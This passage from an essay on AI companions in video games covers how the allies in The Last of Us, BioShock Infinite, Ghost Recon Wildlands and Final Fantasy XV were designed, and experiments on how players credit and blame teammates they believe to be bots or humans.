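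Mark Botta, who worked on the game's infected enemies, sums up the studio's approach in a chapter of Rabin's *Game AI Pro 360*. He wanted to make characters "not stupid before making them smart", and was struck by how much intelligence people attribute to characters that just avoid doing stupid things.

### Testing a follow position

To keep Ellie from walking into walls, the game generates a fan of candidate follow positions around the player and tests each one. Naughty Dog used a version of the same system in *Uncharted 4* (2016), and Chou, in *Behind the Scenes*, a programmer's account of his work on that game, lists the three straight lines that have to be clear:

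1. from the player to the candidate position
2. from the candidate to a point further forward
3. from that forward point back to the player

Suppose the player is walking north. A pillar stands 1.5 metres to the player's left. A wall starts 2 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right, and runs east. A fence starts half a metre ahead and half a metre to the right, and runs north. The game checks 3 metres forward from each candidate.

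| Candidate position | Player to candidate | Candidate to forward point | Forward point to player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m to the left | Blocked by the pillar | Not needed | Not needed |
| 2 m to the right | Clear | Blocked by the wall | Not needed |
| 1 m to the right, 1 m behind | Clear | Clear | Blocked by the fence |
| 1 m to the left, 1 m behind | Clear | Clear | Clear |

The third candidate shows why the last test is necessary. An ally could easily reach that position and walk forward from it without hitting anything. But its forward point is two metres ahead and one metre to the right of the player's line, on the far side of the fence. After a few steps, the ally and the player would be walking on opposite sides of the fence, and the ally might need a long detour to get back to the player. Only the fourth candidate passes all three tests. In a more open place, several would pass,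 and the game would rate them and pick the best.

In *Uncharted 4*, the player can also climb, and allies use a different set of positions on cliffs. When players hopped on and off a ledge, their allies switched back and forth between the two sets, so Chou's team made allies wait to switch until the player had started or stopped climbing and then moved far enough in the new state. Programmers call this hysteresis. The small bonus that stops an ally from flickering between shooting and healing works on the same principle.

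Naughty Dog also carried over a system from *The Last of Us* that lets allies walk in front of the player. Designers draw a path through the level and mark wait points on it. The game finds the player's place on the path and puts a reference point some distance ahead. Suppose the wait points are at 10, 25 and 40 metres and the reference point is 8 metres ahead of the player. When the player reaches 17 metres, the reference point reaches 25, and the ally moves on to wait at 40. If the player then goes back to search a room, a tolerance of 10 metres means the ally won't turn back until the player has returned to the 7-metre mark. Like the goal-side system, this uses a designer's knowledge of the route instead of guesses about the player's next step.

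Hiding needed more work because the game's existing tool, which found cover for human enemies by analysing the level in advance, wasn't good enough for Ellie, who needs cover close to wherever the player crouches. The programmers added a search that runs during play. It casts rays in a circle from the player, records where each one hits something, and combines neighbouring hits on surfaces that face the same way into a single piece of cover. The game then compares all the available cover by how visible it is to enemies now, how visible it is likely to become, and how near it is to the player.

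Joel and Ellie can easily block each other behind a low wall, so Joel can move past her while both stay in cover by reaching over her to the wall. In the open, Ellie stays where she is until the player is about to walk into her, then jumps out of the way and tells the player off. The developers first thought of having her step aside whenever the player approached, but this looked unnatural, and players in playtests rarely tried to walk into her anyway.

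### Guards who cannot see her

This positioning made enemies see Ellie less often, but they still sometimes did. At first, Naughty Dog had enemies attack when they spotted her, as they would with Joel. Players found this frustrating, so late in development the studio gave up on realism here and made enemies ignore her while the player was hidden.

Even a very careful ally makes sneaking harder if enemies can see her. Suppose a player gets through a room unseen 70% of the time alone, and Ellie has a 20% chance of giving them away. If the two risks are independent, the pair succeed 56% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than the player would alone. Making Ellie invisible to enemies returns the figure to 70%, which removes the hindrance but makes sneaking no easier than it would be without her.

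The drawback is that players sometimes see a guard look straight at Ellie and do nothing. Palumbo's *The Last of Us Part II Companion and Enemy AI to be Massively Improved* quotes an interview about the sequel in which co-director Anthony Newman admits that allies in the original were "almost better than the player can be" at stealth. He also explains that the studio couldn't simply hide Ellie further back, because players would feel that they had no ally with them and become lonely. The studio kept her close for this reason, even though it made players more likely to notice guards ignoring her.

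Naughty Dog used other cheats sparingly. Panwar notes that it teleported Ellie only when extremely necessary, and in ways players wouldn't notice. Irrational teleported Elizabeth much more freely, perhaps because she spent fights off screen anyway.

### Making Ellie worse at fighting

Ellie begins the story without a gun. Bruce Straley, the game director, told Siliconera before release that the story would be flat if only one of the two characters developed, so Ellie would learn to do more as she worked with Joel. When the programmers gave her a gun, she became what Kill Screen calls a "killing machine" and made the game too easy. The team lowered her rate of fire, added an animation in which she looks indecisive, and, when she was off screen, had her shoot at enemies who didn't exist.

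Ellie's lower rate of fire makes fights longer. Suppose six enemies attack, the player kills one every ten seconds, and Ellie kills one every five. Together they finish in 20 seconds, and Ellie kills four of the six. If the designers slow her to one kill every 20 seconds, the player kills four and she kills two, but the fight lasts 40 seconds, so the player has twice as long to get hurt. The weaker Ellie still helps, since the player would need a minute alone.

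A stranger measure was to have Ellie shoot at nothing. A player who hears gunfire behind the camera can assume she is holding off an attack, even though every shot goes into empty space. She gets credit for help she isn't giving, which is almost the reverse of an ally who kills some of the enemies before they arrive and gets no credit. Kill Screen presents the measure purely as a way to weaken her, so making her seem busy may have been a side effect, though a convenient one. Lowering her fire rate still further would have weakened her just as much, but she would have sounded idle.

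It is less clear whether her bullets were also weaker than Joel's. Newman recalls that in almost all of Naughty Dog's earlier games, allies did "fake damage", with shots that visibly hurt enemies less than the player's. But Panwar writes that the developers of *The Last of Us* avoided cheating in most ways. Both could be right if Ellie was one of the exceptions Newman allows for, or if weaker bullets were one of the few cheats. The contents page of *Game AI Pro 2*, a 2015 collection with a chapter by Dyckhoff on Ellie, lists "Balancing" and "Cheating" as separate headings under armed combat, which confirms that some cheating took place in fights.

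The team rationed Ellie's gifts of health packs as well, because Dyckhoff wanted players to see a helpful companion, "not an ammo dispenser". The Escapist uses the same phrase for what Irrational wanted to avoid with Elizabeth. Irrational let Elizabeth keep handing out supplies and gave her more to do, such as pointing out enemies, while Naughty Dog had Ellie give less. Scarcity suits a story about survival, and a player who rarely gets a health pack from Ellie may well remember it. If she gave one every few minutes, players would learn to count on it and resent the times when she had nothing.

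### What each technique changed

The table below sorts the main techniques by their effect on the player. The directions of these effects are inferences from how each technique works, because neither talk included win rates for players with and without the ally. A dash means little or no direct effect.

| Technique | Actual help | Perceived help | Cost of having the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth throws supplies when the player runs low | Raised | Raised | – |
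| The game teleports her to a clear throwing position | Raised | Raised | – |
| She points out enemies, who light up | Raised | Raised | – |
| She walks goal side of the player | Raised a little, by showing the way | Raised | Lowered: no need to turn round |
| She keeps out of the way in fights | – | – | Lowered |
| Ellie stabs enemies and throws bottles | Raised | Raised | – |
| She stays close, in tested positions | – | Raised | Lowered |
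| Enemies ignore her while the player hides | – | – | Lowered |
| She rarely gives supplies | Reduced on purpose | Uncertain: fewer gifts, but each stands out | – |
| She fires more slowly | Reduced on purpose | Probably reduced | – |
| She shoots at nothing when off screen | Reduced on purpose | Largely kept | – |

The techniques used for Elizabeth mostly add help and make sure the player sees that it came from her. Those used for Ellie mostly keep her from being a nuisance, and several also reduce how much she helps. They differ because the characters have different abilities. Elizabeth never shoots anyone, so she can help a lot without taking over the fight. Ellie shoots enemies just as the player does, so each one she kills leaves fewer for the player.

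The techniques that keep an ally from causing problems for the player are probably the least visible. Players are unlikely to finish a room thinking that Ellie could have alerted a guard but didn't. Yet the escort characters of the previous decade suggest that players would have quickly noticed if these techniques had been missing.

### Is this deception?

Both studios arranged for players to draw some false conclusions from what they see and hear. A player may believe that Elizabeth found a good position, that Ellie sneaked past a guard, or that gunfire on the left means someone is covering the left. Players know a game is fiction and agree to pretend that Ellie is a girl in a ruined country, but that doesn't obviously mean they agree to be misled about how a fight works when they have to make decisions in it.

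The designers answer that they owe the player an experience, not a simulation. Abercrombie told programmers that they naturally look for the most robust and complete solution, but that as game developers they should look for "the most elegant and player-focused" one. He didn't consider a workaround a compromise if it improved the experience. Robertson, a colleague who focused on Elizabeth's animation, was just as open in the talk *Creating BioShock Infinite's Elizabeth* (2014) that the aim was to create "the illusion of humanity".

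Their experience supports them up to a point. Naughty Dog tried letting enemies see Ellie during stealth, and players disliked it. Botta's chapter describes another case from the same game. The team planned for Clickers, which are blind enemies, to use echolocation, with each bark giving them a brief picture of their surroundings. The echolocation followed real rules, but players couldn't tell how it worked and were confused when a blind monster saw them. Naughty Dog dropped the idea and kept the barks as decoration. Players who can't follow a mechanism may experience it as unfair even when it isn't.

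But this defence covers some tricks better than others. When Elizabeth teleports, the player's mistake about where she was doesn't matter, because the health kit still arrives and works. When enemies ignore Ellie, a player who assumes that she won't give away the player's position is right. But a player who hears Ellie firing on the left and turns to the right is relying on her to deal with any enemies on the left, and she may do nothing about them until the player looks.

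We don't know how often this led players into trouble, and those on lower difficulty settings could recover more easily. The objection holds even if it rarely did, because by the designers' own standard, an ally who lets the player down when the player is counting on her makes the experience worse. Newman made a related argument for the sequel, in which allies' shots do the same damage as the player's and enemies can see allies more often. He wanted players who saw an ally hit an enemy twice to know that one more shot would be enough.

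## Whom players credit and blame: experiments, 2011 to 2018

Researchers can test how much players' opinion of an ally depends on what it does by keeping its behaviour the same and changing what players believe about it. In a typical experiment, each participant plays a cooperative game twice with the same program as a teammate. The experimenter says the teammate is a computer program before one session and a person joining over the network before the other. Half the participants meet the supposed person first, so practice and boredom affect both labels equally, and any consistent difference between the sessions must come from the belief.

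A laboratory at the National University of Singapore ran several experiments of this kind. Tim Merritt, who worked there, developed a theory of why players treat human teammates more favourably, and *Closing the Gap* (Ong, 2014) built on it with two larger experiments. The question matters to any studio whose bots take over from people mid-game, as they do in *Left 4 Dead*, because players might consider a bot a worse teammate even if it plays exactly like the person it replaced.

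### The same risks under two labels

Ong describes one of the laboratory's games, *Capture the Gunner*. Two teammates, shown as circles, must each touch a gunner without getting shot. If a bullet hits either of them, both lose. A player can press a key to attract the gunner's attention, which raises that player's chance of becoming the target by 50% and makes the partner less likely to be shot at. Helping this way is risky for the player and easy to measure, because the computer can record every key press.

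In a 2011 experiment, 40 people played twice with a program as their ally, once told it was a human and once told it was an AI. The program drew fire equally often in both sessions, but players were more likely to notice the risks it took when they thought it was human. The experiment doesn't show whether they missed the AI's risks as they happened or saw them and thought nothing of it. They may have dismissed those risks because drawing fire looks brave in a person but can look like rule-following in a program.

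In a smaller study from the same year, 16 participants played with real people and with programs, and the experimenters sometimes misled them about which they had. What players were told changed how they assigned credit and blame, and it made their judgements of skill inaccurate. *What does the perfect Companion in Games look like?* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2024) summarises research of this kind as showing that AI teammates receive more blame. But the earlier study's 16 participants, spread over four kinds of teammate, are too few to show how large the effect is. What players were told was also not the only thing that varied, because real people play differently from programs.

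These results complicate Irrational Games' approach to Elizabeth, who calls out before she throws supplies so that players know whom to thank. Players can overlook help that happens in front of them if they don't expect it from that teammate. Everyone who plays *BioShock Infinite* knows that Elizabeth is a program, but unlike the circles in *Capture the Gunner*, she has a face, a voice and a story to make up for it.

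### What players said they did

In 2012 the laboratory found that players' memories of their own conduct could be wrong, which is a problem for anyone who relies on interviews. In the study, 32 people played two sessions of a game in which they could protect their teammate by yelling at an enemy to draw its fire. The overwhelming majority said they had done this more for the supposed human, but the game's logs showed that they had done it more for the AI.

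Players reported the opposite of the effect the experiment found, and the experiment does not show why. They may have described the behaviour they thought decent, or remembered protecting a person more vividly than protecting a program.

Ong then tested a harsher choice in *Defend the Pass*, a game in which 30 monsters try to get through a gap while the player and a teammate shoot at them from either side. Before each game, the player places the teammate either under cover, where the teammate is safe, or in the gap. A teammate in the gap blocks part of the way, so fewer monsters escape, but the monsters always kill that teammate in the end. The 73 participants played five games with a teammate labelled as AI and five with one who had a name like James or Jessica. Half could see the team's score.

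| | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate sacrificed, score shown | 71% of games | 55% of games |
| Teammate sacrificed, score hidden | 51% of games | 44% of games |
| Difficulty of the choice out of 10, score shown | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Difficulty of the choice out of 10, score hidden | 1.9 | 4.0 |

Teams earned 10 points for each monster they killed and lost 55 for each one that escaped, so a team that killed 25 of the 30 monsters finished on minus 25. Players who could see the score sacrificed the AI more often than the supposed human, by 16 percentage points, or a little under one extra sacrifice in five games.

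With the score hidden, the gap was 7 points and no longer statistically significant. Ong concludes that hiding the score made players treat the two teammates more alike. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because one gap can be significant and the other not without the two being reliably different. The thesis's figures imply that the gaps differ by about 9.5 points, with a standard error of about 5.7. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The effect on players' feelings is much clearer, as they found the decision about twice as hard when they thought the teammate was a person, whether or not they could see the score.

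In these logs, players were kinder to the supposed human, the opposite of what the 2012 logs showed. The reason may be that in *Defend the Pass* the player decides whether the teammate dies for the team, whereas in the earlier game the player took the risk. People may hesitate to sacrifice another person's character without being any more willing to risk their own.

Both results come from short games made for the laboratory. Ong's participants were students earning course credit, and only 6 of the 73 said they had played a cooperative game with a computer teammate before. People who have played with bots for years may respond differently. Ong also did not formally check whether participants believed the story about the human, because in earlier experience people who doubted it had made this obvious. Any participants who doubted it without showing it would have made the label's effect look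 smaller than it was.

### Why the choice gets harder

Ong explains the difficulty as a conflict between wanting to do well and wanting to be a good teammate, and works through an example based on *Capture the Gunner*. Suppose a player gives their own survival a weight of 0.3 and helping the partner a weight of 0.2. The team's result gets the remaining 0.5, but the example treats it as the same either way. Following research on how people make decisions, a loss counts 2.5 times as much as a gain of the same size. The two options then come out as follows:

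- Drawing fire gains 0.2 for helping and loses 2.5 × 0.3 for the danger, a total of −0.55.
- Staying quiet gains 0.3 for safety and loses 2.5 × 0.2 for letting the partner down, a total of −0.20.

Staying quiet scores 0.35 higher, so the choice is fairly easy. If the player learns from the label that the partner is a person and raises the weight on helping to 0.3, both options come to −0.45 and the choice becomes hard.

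This describes what players reported well, but it does not test the theory independently, because when Ong applies the method to *Defend the Pass*, the weights come from the same players' answers about what they cared about. A match between the results and their behaviour is therefore not very surprising.

A second experiment tested the idea more directly by trying to remove the conflict. In *Return the Ball*, the front paddle bounces a falling ball back up, and the back paddle can't touch the ball. The player chooses who gets which paddle. In one version, the 31 participants had no reason to think the back paddle did anything, so taking the front meant sidelining the teammate. In the other version, 30 participants learned that the back paddle's position affects where the next ball falls, which gave both teammates a job.

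When the back paddle seemed useless, players took the front in 66% of games with the AI and 55% with the supposed human. When the back paddle had a purpose, the figures were 50% and 47%. The difference in emotional difficulty also shrank, from 1.8 against 3.7 to 1.8 against 2.2.

The change between versions is more convincing here, particularly for difficulty, where it is too large to put down to chance. But Ong also changed how the program moved its back paddle, which wandered at random in the first version and moved to set up the next ball in the second. Players may have treated the AI better because they understood its role or because it had become a better partner.

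Either way, the result supports giving an ally work that doesn't compete with the player's, as Irrational did with Elizabeth.

### People and bots in *Left 4 Dead 2*

Commercial games are less controlled than laboratory ones, but players care more about what happens in them. Rina Wehbe, Edward Lank and Lennart Nacke used *Left 4 Dead 2* in a study published in 2017 and reported in full in Wehbe's *Designing Persuasively using Playful Elements* (2021). Each of the 30 participants played on a team of four, half with three people working for the researchers and half with three bots. In each half, the researchers told ten participants the truth about whether their teammates were human and told the other five the opposite.

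The researchers took care to hide the difference. The three human teammates had different levels of skill, triggered certain events at set points and never spoke to the participant. When bots were playing, the same three people played separate games in the room so that the participant still heard mice and keyboards. The person running each session didn't know about the deception. Afterwards a second researcher interviewed the participants and told them the truth.

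Most participants could not tell whether their teammates were people or bots. One who believed her bots were people described Zoey as aggressive, Louis as defensive and Francis as somewhere in between. According to Wehbe, the bots had no such differences, but the participant stood by her account after learning that they were bots.

Conversely, a participant who thought his human teammates were bots freely ignored and abandoned them, though their conduct had given him no reason to. When the researchers told him his teammates were human, he said, "Uh, I just assumed."

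Some participants took competent play as a sign that their teammates were human. One was surprised to see teammates move out of a pool of acid, because he or she expected an AI to stand in it and die. Another reasoned that the teammates must be human because a program couldn't be that good. If players think this way, an AI ally that plays well won't improve their low opinion of AI, because they will assume it is human.

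Participants applied the same double standard to mistakes. They excused a human's errors because people make mistakes, but one said a computer's errors would make them angry because "computers are programmed". Some saw bots as useful equipment, and one called them "walking ammunition boxes", close to how Naughty Dog feared players would see Ellie.

Players sometimes credited the wrong party. When a bot healed one participant, who knew that the teammates were bots, the participant thanked the experimenters. People seem to feel gratitude even when they don't think the helper can receive it, and this participant directed it at the nearest people.

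Barks, the characters' recorded lines, influenced participants more than the researchers expected. Several participants said these lines made their teammates feel like people, especially when a character used someone's name or sounded bad-tempered. The same lines play whether a human or a bot controls the character, so they were no evidence of which one was in control. They also cost far less to produce than better tactics.

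Booth had observed that people enjoy rescuing each other in the first *Left 4 Dead*, partly because they expect to need rescuing soon themselves. The interviews suggest some of this carries over to bots. One participant felt obliged to pretend the bots were people, because they would probably help out later. But the obligation could be weaker than with people, since a player who dies carelessly among bots isn't ruining anyone else's experience. Some participants valued bots because they don't get angry when the player makes a mistake, and because nobody has to be the worst player on the team.

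The study shows clearly how players reason but gives little indication of how common each line of reasoning is, because it reports themes from interviews instead of counts, and each form of deception involved only five people. The disguise was also imperfect. The session leader had wondered why supposedly human teammates didn't help a participant who was stuck, and one participant looked for signs that his team was human because he wanted to annoy real people. The study probably understates what human teammates add, because teammates who could not talk are a poor substitute for friends with headsets.

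Wehbe recommends that studios consider "lying by omission" about which teammates are human. The interviews give a reason for caution, since players who think they are with people feel pressure to perform and worry about ruining someone's evening. A studio that let them worry about bots in this way would burden them for no one's benefit.

### Company at the price of confidence

The relief of playing with someone who can't judge you also appears in questionnaires. Wehbe summarises an experiment that compared human and computer-controlled teammates using players' ratings and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp sensors. With human teammates, players felt more connected to others but less competent, and they experienced less flow, or full absorption in an activity. They also had more brain activity in the alpha, theta and beta frequency bands, which the researchers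 interpreted as "mentalising", or working out what other people are thinking.

That interpretation is plausible, but brain activity in these bands can rise for many reasons. The teammates in this experiment also differed in who controlled them, not just in how they were labeled, so the extra effort may have come from coordinating with less predictable partners. Another experiment, which had a second person present in every condition, found differences in the pleasure and arousal players reported but no significant difference in its physiological measures.

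The finding about flow is the least secure. Wehbe cites earlier research that found more flow when people played online with humans than with computers. But that research was about opponents, and a human opponent may absorb players for the same reason a human teammate distracts them, which is that they have to keep thinking about the other person.

If the finding about competence holds up, players may feel more capable after playing with an AI ally than after playing with a human one. This would suit a studio like Valve, which held Alyx back so that players would feel they had earned their victories. It would also help explain why the ally gets little credit, since players who feel more competent have less reason to attribute their success to outside help.

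### What players want from an ally

The label experiments mostly used anonymous teammates. Emmerich and colleagues studied companions as characters, and asked how they affect players' experiences and expectations. As Bouquet and colleagues report, they concluded that companions shape both more than any other non-player characters do, because they are nearly always there. They identified 16 characteristics that matter in designing one:

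| Group | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| General characteristics | Appearance, personality, own agenda |
| General capabilities | Awareness, emotional intelligence, social relations |
| Behaviour | Sensitivity to context, autonomy, initiative and activity |
| Communication | With the player, with other characters |
| Relation to the player | Interdependence, power dynamics, obligations |
| Significance | Relevance to the story, relevance to play |

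Of the 16 items, relevance to play comes closest to describing actual help. Most of the others describe what kind of person the companion seems to be. Emmerich and colleagues also found that games were weakest at showing emotion outside scripted scenes. A companion may weep convincingly in a cutscene but not react when the player nearly dies in a fight.

A list like this can't show which characteristics matter most. Markus and colleagues turned a revised version of it into a questionnaire and gave it to 247 German-speaking players, who each recalled a game they had played with a companion. They then correlated the players' ratings of the companion with how much they had enjoyed playing with it. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means two things are unrelated. The companion's social relations correlated with enjoyment at 0.56, its personality and emotional intelligence at 0.53, its relevance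 to play at 0.44, and its appearance at only 0.25.

Players who enjoyed a companion tended to remember it as sociable and emotionally perceptive, and to a slightly lesser extent as important in play. This fits the affection for Ellie, who contributes rather little in fights. But the survey can't show that personality caused the enjoyment. Someone who loved a companion may rate everything about it highly, and people asked to recall a companion will tend to pick a memorable one. Importance in play was also the players' own judgment, and no one checked whether the companions they rated as important had improved their results.

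An experiment can avoid the problem of memory by changing the companion itself. Brandstätter, Hagmann and colleagues (2021), in *I Will Stand by You*, had people play a puzzle game with a pet that acted partly on its own and with one that showed no independent behaviour. The more autonomous pet gave players a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of being with another being. But only ten people took part, the effect extended only to basic forms of social presence, and some players said the bond ended with the game, so the results justify little more than a larger experiment.

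### Measuring help when belief matters

These studies leave ratings as a poor measure of actual help, even when players answer honestly. Suppose players win 60% of fights alone. Researchers build a strong teammate, with whom players win 70%, and a weak one, with whom they still win 60%. Each teammate plays under both labels, and the players rate it out of 10. With invented ratings, the results might look like this:

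| Teammate | Win rate | Rating when labelled AI | Rating when labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70% | 6 | 8 |
| Weak | 60% | 4 | 6 |

A strong AI teammate adds 10 percentage points to the win rate and a weak human one adds nothing, but players in a survey comparing only these two would rate both 6, and researchers might conclude that they help equally. To tell how much of a rating comes from the label and how much from the help, researchers need to test all four combinations of AI or human label and strong or weak help, and include players with no teammate.

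The invented win rates stay the same under both labels, but real ones might not, because how much an ally helps depends partly on how players use it, which depends on what they believe it is. In *Defend the Pass*, placing the teammate in the gap lets the team kill more monsters, and players who could see the score did this more often when they thought the teammate was an AI. The same program could therefore improve the team's score more when labeled an AI, even though players showed it less consideration under that label.

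Researchers still need to question players, because logs don't record motives or whether players felt helped. A log can show that a player drew fire eleven times, but not whether the player did so out of loyalty, by accident or to see what the key did. However, the 2012 experiment shows that players' answers are unreliable as a record of events. A studio can therefore treat a tester's remark that the ally "never helps" as reliable evidence of how the ally comes across, but should check the recording before making the ally stronger. If the ally helped and the tester missed it, the tester may not notice the extra strength either.

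*Beyond Competitive Gaming* (2025) combines these kinds of evidence to examine how casual players judge their teammates' performance, rather than whether they think those teammates are human. It uses EEG to measure mental workload, a questionnaire to measure frustration, video of how players cooperated, and interviews about their choices.

The results of the original label experiments may also be out of date. The participants expected so little of computer teammates that good play could persuade someone a bot was human. Players who know that AI can be highly skilled might notice more of what it does for them. Or they might take good play for granted and judge every mistake more harshly, like the *Left 4 Dead 2* participant who would forgive a person but not a program. A new version of these experiments would need to ask players before the first game how good they expect each teammate to be,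 because "AI" no longer means to them what it meant to a student in 2011.

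## Allies that cannot fail and allies that play fair, 2016 to 2020

Ellie's invisibility to guards in the first *The Last of Us* was a late fix for one frustrating problem. Ubisoft applied the same principle to a whole squad in *Ghost Recon Wildlands* (2017), making sure the allies' most important actions could not fail. Naughty Dog moved the other way in *The Last of Us Part II* (June 2020) and tried to make allies follow more of the player's rules. The designers of *Final Fantasy XV* and *The Last Guardian* (both 2016) and *God of War* (2018) worried at least as much about whether an ally seemed alive.

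### Three rules for a squad

*Wildlands* sends four soldiers into a fictional version of Bolivia to dismantle a drug cartel. Someone playing alone controls one of them, and the game controls the other three, Holt, Midas and Weaver. Mathias Rolland explained how Ubisoft built them in a 2017 conference talk, which Game Developer retells alongside an attack on one of the cartel's bases. The small team responsible worked from three rules:

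1. Support the player without stealing the limelight.
2. React to the surroundings and help where necessary.
3. Follow the player's orders as well as the circumstances allow.

The first two conflict, because a squad that helped as much as possible would clear the base while the player watched. The setting made all three harder to follow, because players can attack a base from any side, on foot or by helicopter, while patrols, rebels and civilians wander through. Irrational could place Elizabeth's target positions along a known route, but Ubisoft could not know where a player would be when the shooting started.

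### One attack on a base

As the player approaches a base, a group of systems called Overlord identifies every enemy within about 100 metres and records whether the player and the squad can see each one. The squadmates follow a trail of points that the player's character leaves behind. Once they reach the base, Overlord steers them away from places where an enemy would spot them.

The squad's careful routes are mostly cosmetic. Enemies cannot see the squad as long as the player stays hidden and gives no movement orders. When a helicopter passes overhead, the player has to lie down until it leaves, but the three squadmates would be safe even in plain view on a roof.

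Another system, Smart Recon, looks for nearby enemies and useful targets such as generators and air defences. It grades them by how relevant they seem and whether the player could take them out. A squadmate then announces the find, and it appears on the player's map. Sometimes the squadmate could not have seen the enemy or target he reports, but it really is there, so the information is just as useful.

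The player can now mark up to three enemies for a "sync shot", in which the squad kills them all on command. Ubisoft's team called this the Magic Shot because the squadmates aim and fire, but the enemies die whether or not a bullet hits them. The game even allows some shots round corners. If the target is inside a bunker with no conceivable line of fire, though, the squadmate tells the player that he can't take the shot.

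Very good marksmen would not have been reliable enough. If each squadmate hit 90% of the time, all three would hit in about 73% of sync shots, and any surviving enemies would raise the alarm in the rest. A player who used five sync shots to clear a base would see at least one miss about 79% of the time, through no fault of their own.

When the player starts a gunfight, on purpose or by accident, the squad closes in and attacks. A system called Balance of Power adjusts how much damage their shots do, how often they attack and how much damage they can take. It boosts them at the start, when the player is most likely to be caught in the open. After that, they do better when the player does better.

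Here a player who avoids damage and kills quickly gets a stronger squad, while one who is losing can't count on the squad to win the fight. Games that adjust their difficulty usually do the opposite and help struggling players. This design fits the limelight rule, because a squad that grew stronger whenever the player did badly would win the fights in which the player had contributed least. But it also means that the allies' gunfire may help good players more than poor ones, so a single average of the squad's help would hide a large difference.

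Less skilled players get help from the Revive Manager instead. When the player goes down, it picks a squadmate and makes sure he reaches them. If enemies surround the player, the squadmate kills the nearest ones with Magic Shots. If the player has fallen on a rooftop or an awkward ledge, he teleports there, as a last resort directly on top of the body. Ubisoft let the rescuer clear the area and reach the player at the same time, whereas a *Left 4 Dead* bot had to choose which to do first.

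The other three squad members also teleport into their seats if the player drives off without waiting. If the vehicle is too small, they rejoin the player at the next stop. A fight that drags on will still kill the player.

### Whose fault it is when guards notice

The visibility rule does more than protect the player from the squad's mistakes. It also controls whom the player can blame. Guards can discover the team in two ways:

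- They see the player. Everyone then becomes a target, but the player was the one in view.
- They see a squadmate whom the player has ordered to move. The order switches off the squadmate's invisibility, so the player is again responsible for sending him there.

Weaver never ruins twenty minutes of scouting by wandering in front of a guard on his own. *Game Developer* tells players "that's on you" if guards spot a squadmate who is following a movement order.

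Naughty Dog had shifted blame away from Ellie more gently, by keeping her close to Joel. Ubisoft's version relies less on the player's willingness to forgive the ally, but it is not entirely fair. The player chooses only Weaver's destination, so if the game's route takes him past a guard, the player suffers for a decision they didn't make.

The player may also have learned the wrong lesson from the squad's earlier behaviour. For half an hour the three men have crept behind the player unnoticed, even where a guard had a clear view. Someone who doesn't know the rule could reasonably conclude that the men are superb at sneaking and that it is safe to send one ahead, but doing so removes the protection.

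Players who do know the rule are instead tempted never to give movement orders. A squadmate left alone can't be seen and can still kill on command from wherever he stands, so leaving him there is often safer than moving him.

### What solo players missed

*Game Developer*'s writer called it refreshing to see a big game make such concessions. But in *Ghost Recon Wildlands Team AI*, written for a fan site devoted to the series, Bluefox complained that playing alone with the squad was nothing like playing with friends. Solo players couldn't shoot from a vehicle while a squadmate drove. A trailer had shown Weaver left behind to keep watch over a mission at night, which implied that solo players could plan with the squad as a group of friends would, but Bluefox thought the game lacked that layer of tactics.

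The complaint is about the range of the squad's abilities, not their reliability. A sync shot always works, but it is one of only a few things the player can ask for, whereas a friend on a headset will agree to try nearly anything and may get it wrong. Developers who guarantee that every command works probably offer fewer commands, because they have to make each one work everywhere on an enormous map.

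Bluefox was a devoted fan with high expectations of tactical play and can't speak for everyone who bought the game. Ubisoft released the sequel, *Ghost Recon Breakpoint*, without AI teammates in 2019 and added them in a July 2020 update, which suggests that solo players wanted the squad despite its limits. In *Ghost Recon*, an interview with two of the game's developers, Sánchez (2020) reports that the new teammates kept the features of the old ones, including orders, the sync shot and the ability to revive the player, and that players could switch them off from the menu at any time.

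### Friends who notice the driving

*Final Fantasy XV* (2016) also gives the player three allies, Prompto, Gladiolus and Ignis, who travel across the country by car with Prince Noctis. Its designers wanted players to feel that they were actually these allies' friends, which no Magic Shot could guarantee. Prasert Prasertvithyakarn, who led the design of the "buddies", describes creating that feeling as his job in GDC's *Speaker Q&A*, published before a 2018 talk.

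He had told a convention audience three years earlier that people take AI characters for granted because in most games they are only there for the story (Gematsu, 2015). The summary of Prasertvithyakarn's 2018 talk gives a practical reason to change this. Players of a modern open-world game spend 99% of their time playing rather than watching cutscenes. If a character's personality appears only in cutscenes, most players will spend dozens of hours beside someone with no personality.

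The buddies in *Final Fantasy XV* react to small things. GameGrin's *Bringing Life to the NPC's of Final Fantasy XV Using AI* (2018) reports that all three lurch forward in their seats and complain when the player brakes too hard. If Noctis swings his sword too close to one of them, the friend dodges and scolds him for being clumsy. Prompto takes photographs, including selfies, throughout the journey, timed by a program that Prasertvithyakarn created.

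A complaint about braking doesn't help the player win fights, but it shows that the passengers noticed something the player did a second ago, which a recorded cutscene can't do. Emmerich and colleagues had found that games were weakest at showing emotion outside scripted scenes, and these reactions target that weakness.

The studio's technical staff described the change as a move from scripted to autonomous characters. Miyake and Manabe (2018), in *Game AI techniques from algorithmic approach to machine learning*, give the example of a monster near a pond. In the scripted version, a designer writes that the monster should walk around area B while the player is in area A, and attack when the player enters B. In the autonomous version, the designer gives the monster a map that shows which points are visible from which others, and a way of reasoning about the terrain. The monster can then work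 out where to stand to hide, or to be seen so that the player feels threatened. Designers still write the rules for this reasoning, so an ally built this way remains a scripted ally, but they don't have to foresee every place where it will use those rules.

Prompto and his camera are a good example of another point in their slides, that AI in general exists to solve problems but a game character's AI doesn't necessarily have to.

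Prasertvithyakarn acknowledges that scripted scenes tell a better story, because the designer knows exactly what will reach the audience. With AI, he says, "we cannot 100% guarantee" the intended experience, but players know that what happened to them was theirs alone. Ubisoft could not accept this uncertainty for a sync shot, since a squadmate who misses, even at an interesting moment, ruins the attack. It matters little for Prompto's photographs, because the player can ignore a dull one.

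Even reviewers who found the game's story thin or unfinished often praised the company of the four friends. They were responding to the writing, acting and animation as well as the AI, so it is impossible to tell from their praise how much the reactions to braking and sword swings contributed.

### A button for Atreus

In *God of War* (2018), Kratos fights alongside his son, Atreus. Kratos had been famous since 2005 for slaughtering enemies without help. According to GDC Vault's summary of a 2019 talk about Atreus, the challenge was to make him feel vital while keeping Kratos's style of combat.

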